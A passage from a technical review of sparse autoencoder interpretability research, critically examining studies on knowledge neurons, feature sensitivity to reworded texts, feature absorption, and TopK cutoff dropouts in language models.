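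For comparison, they ran the same filter on neurons chosen by activation alone. They also collected new sentences from the web to see whether the neurons responded to a fact stated outside the templates.

| Measure | Neurons chosen by contribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
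| Change in the right answer's probability with the neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change with the neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web texts with both subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on web texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by activation also passed the rewording filter. They recur across rewordings of the fact because they are almost as active on random texts as on texts about it.

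Switching off the neurons chosen by contribution has a large effect partly because the contribution score measures that effect. The web texts are a more independent test. The neurons for the Dublin fact averaged an activation of about 6 on sentences that called Dublin the capital, and 1.27 on a sentence that recommended it as a destination.

### Facts whose neurons change with the wording

The filter assumes that a fact has neurons that recur. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They used ParaRel prompts and three methods of finding neurons, including the one from Dai and colleagues. For each fact they calculated a consistency score:

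CS = (neurons found for at least two rewordings) / (neurons found for at least one)

The score's numerator is lenient because it counts any neuron that appears for at least two of the rewordings. Even so, all three methods gave 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8b a score below 0.1, the cutoff for calling a fact inconsistent. The share was 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2. The facts above the cutoff weren't very consistent either, with an average score in LLaMA3-8b between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the method.

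Chen and colleagues sorted facts into consistent and inconsistent groups by their scores, then supported the division with a significance test on the same scores. The test adds no evidence for the division, because sorting by score already makes the groups' scores differ.

A low score can also come from noise in the search for neurons. Suppose each of nine rewordings yields four neurons that all nine share and five that no other rewording yields. The score is 4/(4 + 45), or about 0.08, so the fact counts as inconsistent. The filter of Dai and colleagues would discard the 45 unshared neurons and return the four shared ones. The two studies could therefore describe the same neurons, even though one reports a stable set and the other reports inconsistency.

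The editing experiments count against this reading. Chen and colleagues erased the weights attached to the neurons for one wording and checked whether the model also lost the fact in other wordings. If the wordings shared a core of neurons, that core would be among the erased neurons and the loss should carry over. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the carry-over score was only 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. The erasure was only moderately successful even on the original wording, scoring 0.34, so some of the knowledge was stored elsewhere. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the carry-over score to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, and cut the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

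Chen and colleagues conclude that for most facts, the neurons depend on how the question is worded, and that the model's attention mechanism selects them anew each time. A researcher who uses only one phrasing may therefore find a unit specific to that phrasing. SAE features might do better, since researchers built SAEs to find units with one meaning each.

### New texts without a description

Tian and colleagues start from the texts on which an SAE feature fires, because the feature doesn't come with a fact to reword. They run the language model over 2 million tokens, in stretches of 128, and cut out each activating token with ten tokens on either side. For each feature they keep the ten snippets with the strongest activations and sample five more, favoring strong ones.

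The researchers give OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the 15 snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and instruct it to write new ones that keep what all the examples share and vary only what differs among them. They request all the new texts at once because separate requests gave less varied results. They then run ten new texts through the model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten texts on which it fires.

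Earlier work usually chose or wrote the test texts from a written description of the feature. If the feature didn't fire on one of these texts, either the feature or the description could be wrong, as with the watermelon feature labelled "fruit". But if a neuron doesn't fire on text that fits its description, the description is wrong, because the neuron is part of the language model. In preliminary trials, adding an automatically generated description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples they read, Tian and colleagues attributed this to descriptions that were too general.

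Even without a written description, GPT-4.1-mini still has to interpret the examples to work out what they share, and nobody can read that interpretation. The test is also easier to pass than one based on a label. If a feature for harmful requests fires only on questions about explosives, its 15 examples will all be about explosives, and so will the new texts. The feature could score 1.0 while missing every other kind of harmful request. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because it means the feature missed texts very close to those on which it fires.

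### How many interpretable features miss

The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met two entry conditions. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

Of these features, 1,347 had automated interpretation scores of at least 0.9, which would normally mark them as well understood. Among them, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, 23 (1.7%) had one of at most 0.2, and eight did not fire on any of their new texts.

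Ten texts per feature is a small sample, so some low scores will be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the texts were independent, about 44 would score 0.5 or lower, so chance could account for a good part of the 82 that did. The expected number scoring 0.2 or lower would be only about 0.1, so chance can't account for the 23 that did. However, the texts are not fully independent, because one request produces all ten and a misreading of the examples could spoil them all.

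Three of the eight features with zero sensitivity may have failed simply because their new texts began with the words that should have activated them, leaving no preceding context. About 30% of all the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the target, and 1.5% had none. Failures were more common when few tokens came before the target, although most such texts still activated the feature. Massive activations often occur at a text's first token, which makes features hard to test there.

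Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the interpretation score. Some of the disagreement comes from features with high sensitivity but low interpretation scores. When the researchers read these features' examples, they mostly found a clear meaning that the automated score did not reflect. Sensitivity had a correlation of −0.06 with activation frequency, so frequent features did not tend to have higher sensitivity, and correcting for the base rate would change little here. Its correlation with the highest cosine similarity to any other feature was 0.06, so near-duplicates were about as sensitive as other features.

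### Did the new texts have the right meaning?

A feature's failure to activate on a new text counts against it only if the text resembles the feature's activating examples. Tian and colleagues tested this resemblance by showing annotators several activating examples for a feature and one further text, and asking them to rate how closely that text matched. The annotators did not know whether the text was one of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature, one of 24 true examples, or one of 16 texts written for a different feature. All the features had interpretation scores of at least 0.9.

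The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the true examples. They called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. The texts for other features all received one of the two lowest ratings, so the annotators could recognize a mismatch.

With 24 true examples, the four-point gap has a standard error of about nine points, so the failed texts may be just as good as the true ones or appreciably worse. At least one of the researchers was also an annotator, but this matters less because the annotators worked blind. Even with a larger sample, a person who can't tell two texts apart may be overlooking a pattern the feature responds to, such as a construction or an unusual token. In that case the feature has a narrower meaning than its examples suggest to a human reader, and its label would still be unreliable, but because the reader missed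 the pattern.

Copying from the examples would have inflated the scores, so the researchers looked for shared strings of tokens ending at the activating token. A new text and an example shared a string of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two examples of the same feature and 4.3% for two new texts. Long copied passages therefore do not explain the high scores of most features.

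### Wider dictionaries and more active features

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same layer. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of a million, so the average miss rate was roughly twice as high in the larger dictionaries. Among dictionaries of the same size, sensitivity was higher in those with a higher L0, the average number of features active on a token. Both trends remained after the researchers reweighted the features so that every dictionary had the same mix of activation frequencies.

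They report the same decline with width for seven SAE designs in SAEBench, a public benchmark collection, but this evidence is much weaker. In their breakdown by model and design, every average after filtering lies between 0.978 and 0.987, for widths from 4,000 to 65,000. A decline within that range matters little in practice. The evidence for a meaningful decline with width therefore comes from the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which come from one layer of one model.

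The link with L0 is not clearly a good sign, because a dictionary that lets more features fire on each token gives every feature more chances to fire on both the right and the wrong texts. Tian and colleagues did not measure precision, so their results can't show whether the additional firings were correct.

### Features that the test excludes

The entry conditions exclude many features, and some kinds more than others. A feature must have at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, which excludes rare ones. It must also still fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers have cut them to about 21 tokens. This second condition is necessary because a feature that fails to fire on a shortened version of its own text would also fail on short new texts. But it favours features whose meaning fits into a few words. A feature for the topic of a whole document, or for a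 question asked three paragraphs earlier, is unlikely to qualify.

In the Gemma Scope comparison, this filtering removed 51% of features at width 65,000 and 79% at a million. If the filter mainly removes unreliable features, the true decline with width is steeper than the reported one, because the wide dictionaries lost more of them. The filter does seem to remove low scorers. Across 112 SAEs in SAEBench, average sensitivity was 0.830 before filtering and 0.983 after, and for one set of Pythia dictionaries it rose from 0.569 to 0.981. However, the lower figures include both features that are truly unreliable and features that merely need a longer passage, and the test cannot separate them. Tian and colleagues repeated the Gemma Scope comparison with different cutoffs, and the trends held.

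The tested features are a favourable group because they are fairly common, depend on little context and have labels that predict their firing well. Of these features, 6.1% fail to fire on at least half of their new texts. The share for a whole dictionary is unknown.

### Changes in strength

The test also ignores activation strength, an omission that Tian and colleagues acknowledge.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the size of the change instead. They took 1,000 English prompts and altered each one in six ways. Some alterations left the request alone but added irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper, and others made small edits to punctuation or wording. They read the activations at the same target token each time. For each feature f, they averaged the absolute change over the altered versions:

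h = average of | f(altered prompt) − f(original prompt) |

The study selected, from the features with the largest changes, those that moved in the same direction in most of the alterations. In all 27 SAEs, which covered eight language models, changes of context and wrapper moved the selected features more than local edits did. On new alterations of the same kind, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for features drawn at random from the same pool. The changes are therefore largely systematic, and averaging over more prompts would not remove them.

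The features were selected because they change most, so the results don't show how stable a typical feature is. Not every change is a fault, because the activations at a token carry information about the text before it, and a feature for formatted documents should respond to a wrapper. But the changes matter to someone who uses features to monitor a model. Mei and Ma trained safety classifiers on the SAE features of two models, froze the classifiers and then altered the prompts. Twenty selected features accounted for 43% of the total feature-by-feature change in the classifier's score in one model and 56% in the other.

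### Feature absorption

Some misses happen because a more specific feature fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always clear. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short". Feature 1085, whose examples are all variants of "short", fires on that word instead.

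The model still represents the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates words starting with S from others. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as the main feature does on those words. When the researchers set feature 1085 to zero, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. When they first removed only the S component from feature 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This phenomenon is called feature absorption because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

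Absorption happens because it makes the SAE's job cheaper. Suppose that a batch of text contains 100 words starting with S, of which ten are "short". Let the S direction and the "short" direction have length 1 and be at right angles. With one feature for each, the S feature fires at 1 on all 100 words and the "short" feature fires at 1 on ten of them, for a total activation of 110. Alternatively, the "short" feature can point halfway between the two directions and fire at √2, or about 1.41:

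√2 · (s + t)/√2 = s + t

Here s is the S direction and t is the "short" direction. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the S feature can now stay at zero on "short". Total activation falls to 90 + 14.1 = 104.1, so a penalty on activation favours the second arrangement. This arrangement also suits a TopK autoencoder, because "short" now uses one of the k allowed active features instead of two.

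This requires a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial dataset of four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four exactly. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. Many of the concepts people want to find in a language model form such hierarchies. For example, every algebra problem is also mathematics, and every request for a bomb recipe is also a harmful request.

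The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the width or the L0 did not eliminate it. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, where recall is the share of words starting with that letter on which the feature fires. Raising the L0 tended to lower precision and increase recall. This suggests the higher sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found at high L0 came with some loss of precision.

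Absorption would also help explain why sensitivity falls with width, because a wider dictionary has room for more specific features that can fire in place of general ones. Tian and colleagues did not test this, and their method is poorly suited to detecting absorption. For feature 6510, both the examples and the new texts would contain a mixture of S words. The feature would get a perfect score unless "short" or another absorbed word happened to appear in the ten new texts. Researchers can find such gaps with the first-letter task because they can check the entire vocabulary, but they can do this for few meanings.

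Nor is absorption the only reason for misses. Huang and colleagues trace others to the TopK cutoff.

A miss through absorption is a fault in one feature rather than in the whole dictionary, because another feature still encodes the information. For example, someone monitoring feature 6510 has to monitor 1085 as well to catch "short". It is hard to know which other features to include.

### A penalty across samples

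The usual penalties look at one token at a time, and on each token absorption is a saving. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a penalty that compares whole batches. The name stands for cross-sample consistency regularization. For each feature i in a dictionary of n, they find the feature j whose direction is most similar and add the term

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ² · ( ‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖ )

Zᵢ is the list of feature i's activations over all tokens in the batch, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. ρᵢ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if the similarity is negative.

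In the example with 100 S words, the part in brackets is √100 + √10, or about 13.2, for two clean features and √90 + √20, or about 14.0, with absorption, which reverses the preference. Once the S feature is active on 90 words, making it active on ten more adds little to the square root, whereas raising the "short" feature from 1 to 1.41 adds a good deal. The factor ρ² strengthens the effect because it is zero for the clean pair, whose directions are at right angles, and 0.5 for the absorbed pair. Without this factor, unrelated features would come under pressure to merge.

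The argument works only if the general feature often occurs alone. If "short" were the only S word in the batch, the part in brackets would be lower with absorption (4.5) than without it (6.3). Jin and colleagues derived the condition under which their penalty works against absorption and found that it held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs in trained SAEs.

The main comparison uses dictionaries of 65,536 features trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five random seeds for each method. Batch TopK, the starting point, limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each token. OrtSAE adds a penalty for features with similar directions. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each must reconstruct the activations by itself. The absorption rate measures how often a feature for a word's first letter fails to fire while a feature for that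 specific word does. The output score compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations, and a score of 1 means no change.

| Method | Absorption rate | Output score | Automated interpretation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| Batch TopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.931 |
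| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.931 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening reconstruction. Its advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because the 95% intervals (0.066 ± 0.019 and 0.082 ± 0.020) overlap. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but weaker reconstruction, which Jin and colleagues consider a drawback. Some users would still accept the difference of 0.003 in the output score.

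In the last column, absorption differed by a factor of five between the methods, but the automated interpretation score did not reflect this difference.

The benefit varied between models. C²R reduced the absorption rate from 0.147 to 0.041 in Llama-3-8B, but in Qwen3-8B the rate started at just 0.007. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty could also suppress distinct features that have moderately similar directions.

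They did not measure sensitivity on new texts, so it is unknown whether C²R would raise the sensitivity of features like the 23 that Tian and colleagues found. Matryoshka SAEs give reason for caution, because they had the lowest absorption rate in this comparison, yet Tian and colleagues report that their sensitivity also declined with width. Before filtering, the Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had an average sensitivity of 0.776, the lowest of the seven designs at that width.

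## Why features drop out when a sentence is reworded

Absorption makes a feature miss particular words. Huang and colleagues study a different cause of misses, the rule a TopK autoencoder uses to choose its active features. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o reword sentences from web pages, and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. They then measured the features' sensitivity on the paraphrases. Most of their results come from a "validation collection" of 148 pairs, each an original sentence and its paraphrase.

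### The cutoff and the active margin

A TopK encoder picks the k highest scores, then sets any negative ones among them to zero. A feature that was active on the original sentence can therefore drop out if its score falls out of the top k, or if its score stays in the top k but is no longer positive.

Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. If a paraphrase raises the fourth score to 2.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the fourth feature overtakes the third, whose activation falls from 2.0 to zero.

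The active margin measures how close a feature is to this fate:

mᵢ = aᵢ − a₍ₖ₊₁₎

The margin of an active feature i is mᵢ = aᵢ − a₍ₖ₊₁₎, where aᵢ is its score and a₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the highest score among the features that were not selected. In the example, the third feature has a margin of 0.1 and the first has a margin of 3.1. If a paraphrase changes the margin by η, an unselected feature overtakes feature i when η < −mᵢ. If η varies about equally for all features, those with small margins should drop out most often.

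This margin ignores the second way of dropping out. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, uses a definition that covers both:

μᵢ = aᵢ − max(a₍ₖ₊₁₎, 0)

The difference matters for the example that Huang and colleagues give in their main text. The original sentence describes the band BIGBANG as one of those musical entities that transcend language, and the paraphrase calls it a musical group that surpasses language barriers. Feature 335 ranks 128th on the original. Since k is 128, it is the last feature kept, 0.022 above the feature ranked 129th. On the paraphrase it ranks 155th, so at least 27 features that were below it are now above it.

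But feature 335 may never have been active. Huang and colleagues chose their examples by rank alone, and they note that the score on the original is often zero or negative in such cases. They also give only the feature's number, so a reader can't judge whether the paraphrase kept what the feature responds to. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that most features at layer 8 of GPT-2 respond to at least one common sequence of up to six tokens. A feature for the word "transcends" should switch off when a paraphrase changes the word to "surpasses".

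### Width against active budget

People who train larger dictionaries often raise the active budget, k, along with the width. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 features with k = 32 to 12,288 features with k = 128, the sensitivity of what they call rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. To separate the effects of width and budget, they trained 27 SAEs, covering every combination of three widths and three budgets with three seeds each.

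| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget k | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Rare-feature sensitivity, averaged over widths | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Rare-feature sensitivity, averaged over budgets | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k cost 14.8 percentage points, while the averages for the three widths lie within 1.9 points of each other. Reconstruction moved the other way. At the largest width, the error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose, so someone choosing k by reconstruction alone would choose the setting with the least sensitive features. (A larger k may also make features harder to find again after retraining, according to a result of Paulo and Belrose that *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites.)

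The effect of k is much too large to come from the choice of seeds. In the main experiment, the standard deviation across individual SAEs of the largest size was about 3.8 points. Each average in the table covers nine SAEs, so if the other sizes vary as much, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

It is less clear that raising k does this damage in the widest dictionary. Huang and colleagues report two different scores for 12,288 features with k = 128, 0.585 in the main experiment and 0.454 elsewhere, although the reconstruction error is identical and they state that the evaluation procedure was the same. If the score here was 0.585, the other two budgets at that width must have averaged 0.563, and raising k to 128 did no harm. If it was 0.454, the other two averaged 0.628, and the harm is plain. They do not explain the 13-point discrepancy, which is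 nearly as large as the effect of k.

They attribute the effect to crowding. Scores lie closer together lower in the ranking, so a larger k puts the cutoff where a small change can reorder the features. They call an example "near-cutoff" if its kth and (k+1)th scores differ by less than 0.01. The share of near-cutoff examples rose from 10% to 27% to 54% as k increased, but hardly changed with width.

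Li found independent evidence that TopK selection is fragile, using single tokens and published SAEs for the Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a comparable pair of ReLU autoencoders, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU feature fades out gradually, while a TopK feature can drop to zero from well above it.

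Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because longer training reduced crowding but also lowered sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 200,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens, the near-cutoff share fell from 66.5% to 61.8% to 54.0%, while rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.793 to 0.748 to 0.585. That 21-point loss is larger than the one from raising k. Perhaps features become more specific with more training and so depend more on exact wording, but the experiment doesn't test this.

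### How well the margin predicts a dropout

Huang and colleagues took 37,756 cases in which a feature was active on an original text and sorted them by active margin into eight groups of equal size. The share of cases in which the feature was no longer active on the paraphrase fell steadily as the margin grew.

| Active margin | Dropped out | Average rank on original | Average rank on paraphrase |
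|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.156 | 94.1% | 120.0 | 156.3 |
| 0.156–0.337 | 89.6% | 104.0 | 133.4 |
| 0.337–0.561 | 83.0% | 87.9 | 119.5 |
| 0.561–0.875 | 67.7% | 71.9 | 99.2 |
| 0.875–1.31 | 44.7% | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.31–2.1 | 20.3% | 40.6 | 57.3 |
| 2.1–4.47 | 8.0% | 25.6 | 37.7 |
| above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 13.0 |

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the margin predicts which cases drop out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen case that survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The AUROC was 0.728 at layer 8, from a single SAE, and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers of GPT-2.

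However, the eight groups imply an AUROC of about 0.90 for layer 8, so the two figures must come from different sets of cases. The table seems to contain the top 128 features for each of the 295 pairs that Huang and colleagues collected, since 295 × 128 is 37,760. If so, it covers features of every frequency, including many whose scores were never positive. These would count as dropouts even though they were inactive from the start.

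The ranks also suggest that overtaking is not the main cause. In the third group, 83% of cases dropped out, yet the group's average rank on the paraphrase was 119.5, still inside the top 128. Overtaking alone could produce that average if almost all the dropouts landed just below the cutoff. It is more likely that many stayed in the top 128 with scores at or below zero, and a remedy for overtaking would not help those cases.

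Within a single text, ranking features by margin is the same as ranking them by score, because the same cutoff applies to every feature. Much of the result may therefore just reflect that strong activations survive rewording better than weak ones. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, where each feature has its own fixed JumpReLU threshold, so other features cannot displace it. In that autoencoder, 61.8% of the cases nearest the threshold dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it. Closeness to a threshold is therefore enough to cause dropouts, even without competition between features. Raising the threshold would not eliminate them, because other activations would then be close to the new threshold.

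### Pairwise rank stabilization

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose adds a second objective to training. Each step works as follows.

1. Train the SAE to reconstruct single-token activations, as usual.
2. Take an original and its paraphrase, average the activations over the tokens of each, and list the features active on the original.
3. On the paraphrase, find the R features just below the cutoff. In the chosen setting R is 8, so these are the features ranked 129th to 136th.
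4. Combine their scores into one number B, a smooth average that gives more weight to higher scores.
5. Penalize every listed feature whose score on the paraphrase is not at least 0.01 above B.

With γ for the required lead of 0.01 and λ for the weight of the objective, the penalty is

L = λ · average over listed features of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

where

B(x′) = τ · [ log Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(x′)/τ) − log R ]

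The sum is over the R competitors, and τ, set to 1, controls how much the highest scores dominate. If all eight competitors score 0.30, B is also 0.30. A feature that scores 0.25 on the paraphrase is then 0.06 below the required 0.31, so training pushes its score up and the competitors' scores down. A feature that scores 0.40 incurs no penalty.

Seven other objectives served as comparisons. The table gives results for five of them, averaged over five seeds on the validation collection. A feature is "alive" if it fired at least once.

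| Added objective | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| make the two sets of active features agree | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| widen the gap at the cutoff (hinge penalty) | 0.580 | 0.889 | 96.6% |
| widen the margins of rare features only | 0.562 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
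| contrastive alignment of paired texts | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| global margin pressure | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |

Global margin pressure reduced the near-cutoff share from 54.0% to 26.8%, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. Rank stabilization raised sensitivity while leaving the near-cutoff share at 54.4%. An SAE can therefore keep more of its features through a paraphrase even with a crowded cutoff, which weakens crowding as an explanation for the original loss of features.

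Because Huang and colleagues had chosen the method and its settings on the validation collection, they froze both and ran a second test on 856 new source texts with two paraphrases each. Sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 points with a standard error of about 1.3, but almost half of the cases still dropped out. The baseline was 12 points lower than on the first collection, even though the SAEs were the same. Error bars based only on differences between seeds leave out this larger uncertainty from the choice of texts. The second test did not include the objective that had come second, so it is unknown how much of that method's gain would have carried over.

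The penalty does nothing to stop features from firing more often on everything, because it never uses an unrelated text. Huang and colleagues checked with paraphrases of other sources:

| Rare features active on the original | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active on its paraphrase | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Active on a paraphrase of another text | 0.452 | 0.507 |
| Difference | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| Corrected for chance, (S − p)/(1 − p) | 0.43 | 0.50 |

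Of the 6.5 points gained on true paraphrases, 5.5 also appeared on mismatched ones. The corrected score still improves, because a feature that already fires on half of unrelated texts has less room to rise. The improvement related to meaning is smaller than the headline figure, and its size depends on which score is used. Huang and colleagues also report that false positives on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.507 on mismatched paraphrases.

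Results on other models were mixed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity rose by 1.7 points, from 0.929 to 0.946. In Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points, from 0.647 to 0.639, which is within the noise. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method helps more when more scores fall near the cutoff, and the near-cutoff share was 74.4% in Qwen and 18.6% in Gemma. But Qwen had the highest sensitivity of the three models as well as the largest near-cutoff share, although crowding should lower sensitivity. Huang and colleagues advise against comparing these shares between models because each SAE has its own scale of scores. That caution is reasonable, but it also means that the Qwen and Gemma results can't be used to support their explanation.

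### Which features count as rare

Huang and colleagues call the band from 0.5% to 5% of activations rare. In Graham and colleagues' benchmark, "high density" begins at 0.5% for Gemma Scope, and features above 2% are excluded as too common. In the largest GPT-2 dictionary, the average feature can fire on at most about 1% of tokens. Nearly three quarters of the living features fire on less than 0.5%, and the sensitivity averages exclude them.

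| Band | Activation frequency | Features in the largest dictionary | Sensitivity at width 3,072, k = 32 | Sensitivity at width 12,288, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below the rare band | up to 0.5% | 8,758 | not measured | not measured |
| rare | 0.5–5% | 2,599 | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| medium | 5–50% | 511 | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| common | at least 50% | 24 | 0.998 | 0.956 |

The rare band lost 6.5 points and the medium band 6.6, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss as falling on rare features while common ones hold. Only the common band held up better, and much of its score is due to chance. When corrected for chance, the score falls from 0.996 to 0.91 for a feature that fires on half of all inputs, and from 0.98 to 0.56 for one that fires on 90%. The second drop is steeper than the rare band's raw drop. Without the 24 firing frequencies, we can't tell which case is closer to the truth,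 but the raw scores don't establish that common features are stable.

The sample of rare features is also small, with 918 cases from the 148 pairs, or about six per pair. Huang and colleagues state that 131 rare features are active on an average source text, which cannot be right because the SAE keeps at most 128 features of any kind. The figure is probably the number of different rare features active anywhere in the collection. If so, the sensitivity of "rare features" is based on about 5% of the 2,599.

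A fixed frequency band also selects different features at each setting of the factorial, because the maximum average activation frequency is k divided by the dictionary width. This maximum is 4.2% with k = 128 and 3,072 features, near the top of the band, and 0.26% with k = 32 and 12,288 features, below the bottom. Some of the difference between budgets may therefore come from which features fall in the band. Comparing features of equal rank within each dictionary, such as the middle fifth by frequency, would show how much.

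### Averaging the tokens first

The SAEs learned from the activations of single tokens. In the sensitivity test, however, Huang and colleagues average the activations of all the tokens in a text, up to 64, and give the SAE the resulting vector.

This changes which features are active. A feature's score before the cutoff is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so its score on an averaged vector is simply the average of its scores on the tokens. Suppose a feature scores 10 on one token of a 20-token sentence and −1 on each of the other 19. It clearly fires in the sentence. On the averaged vector it scores

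(10 − 19) / 20 = −0.45

and counts as inactive. Conversely, a feature that scores 0.5 on every token, too low to make the top 128 on any of them, might make the top 128 on the average, where the large scores of one-word features have mostly cancelled out. The test therefore favours features with a mild response to the whole text over features with a strong response to one word. It also puts many features close to zero, which would explain why non-positive scores are so common in the top 128.

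In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a token-level SAE to encode each token, then average the resulting feature activations. To encode averaged vectors, they use an SAE trained on averaged vectors. They also measure how often a feature fires in two neighbouring passages of one document and subtract the rate for passages from different documents, so a feature that fires everywhere does not score highly.

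Averaging over tokens could explain two odd results. Features that fire on at most 5% of inputs in the frequency count were active on 45% of mismatched paraphrases, presumably because the count used single tokens. In Qwen models, where massive activations can be far larger than all others, an average that includes them might look nearly the same for every text. Almost any feature active on one text would then be active on the next, regardless of its meaning, which could explain the sensitivity of 0.987 that Huang and colleagues report for their smaller Qwen dictionary. They do not report a mismatched rate for Qwen that would settle this.

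### The disagreement with Tian and colleagues

The two main studies of sensitivity seem to contradict each other. Tian and colleagues found that features were less sensitive in wider dictionaries and, at a given width, more sensitive in dictionaries with more active features. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect and that allowing more active features was harmful.

The results on dictionary width may not conflict. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell by about seven points when width increased sixteenfold, from 65,000 to a million features. If each doubling lowered sensitivity by the same amount, a fourfold increase would lower it by about 3.5 points. In the GPT-2 factorial, which covers a fourfold increase, sensitivity fell by 0.5 points between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. The 95% margin of error was roughly 3.5 points either way, so the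 experiment could easily have missed a drop of about 3.5 points. In Huang and colleagues' own Gemma results, sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.672 at 16,384 features to 0.647 at 65,536, with k fixed at 64.

The two studies do conflict on the active budget, and several differences in design could explain why. The most important is probably which activations each study tests. Tian and colleagues model their new texts mostly on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, while Huang and colleagues start from any text on which the feature is active, however weakly. In the GPT-2 data, features dropped out only 4% of the time in the quarter of cases with the largest margins, which is lower than the miss rates Tian and colleagues found. If a larger k makes features drop out mainly near the cutoff, a test built on strong activations will miss most of the effect.

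The tests also differ in how many chances a feature has to pass. In Tian's test, a feature can pass by firing on any of several tokens, whereas in Huang's test each text is a single vector, so the feature has only one chance. A larger active budget could therefore raise Tian's scores partly by accident. Tian and colleagues also filter out many features before testing, and a large number of these may fire only weakly.

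The type of SAE explains less than one might expect. Gemma Scope's SAEs don't fix how many features can be active at once, while TopK SAEs do. Tian and colleagues saw the same general trend in SAEBench, which includes TopK SAEs, although the differences there were small.

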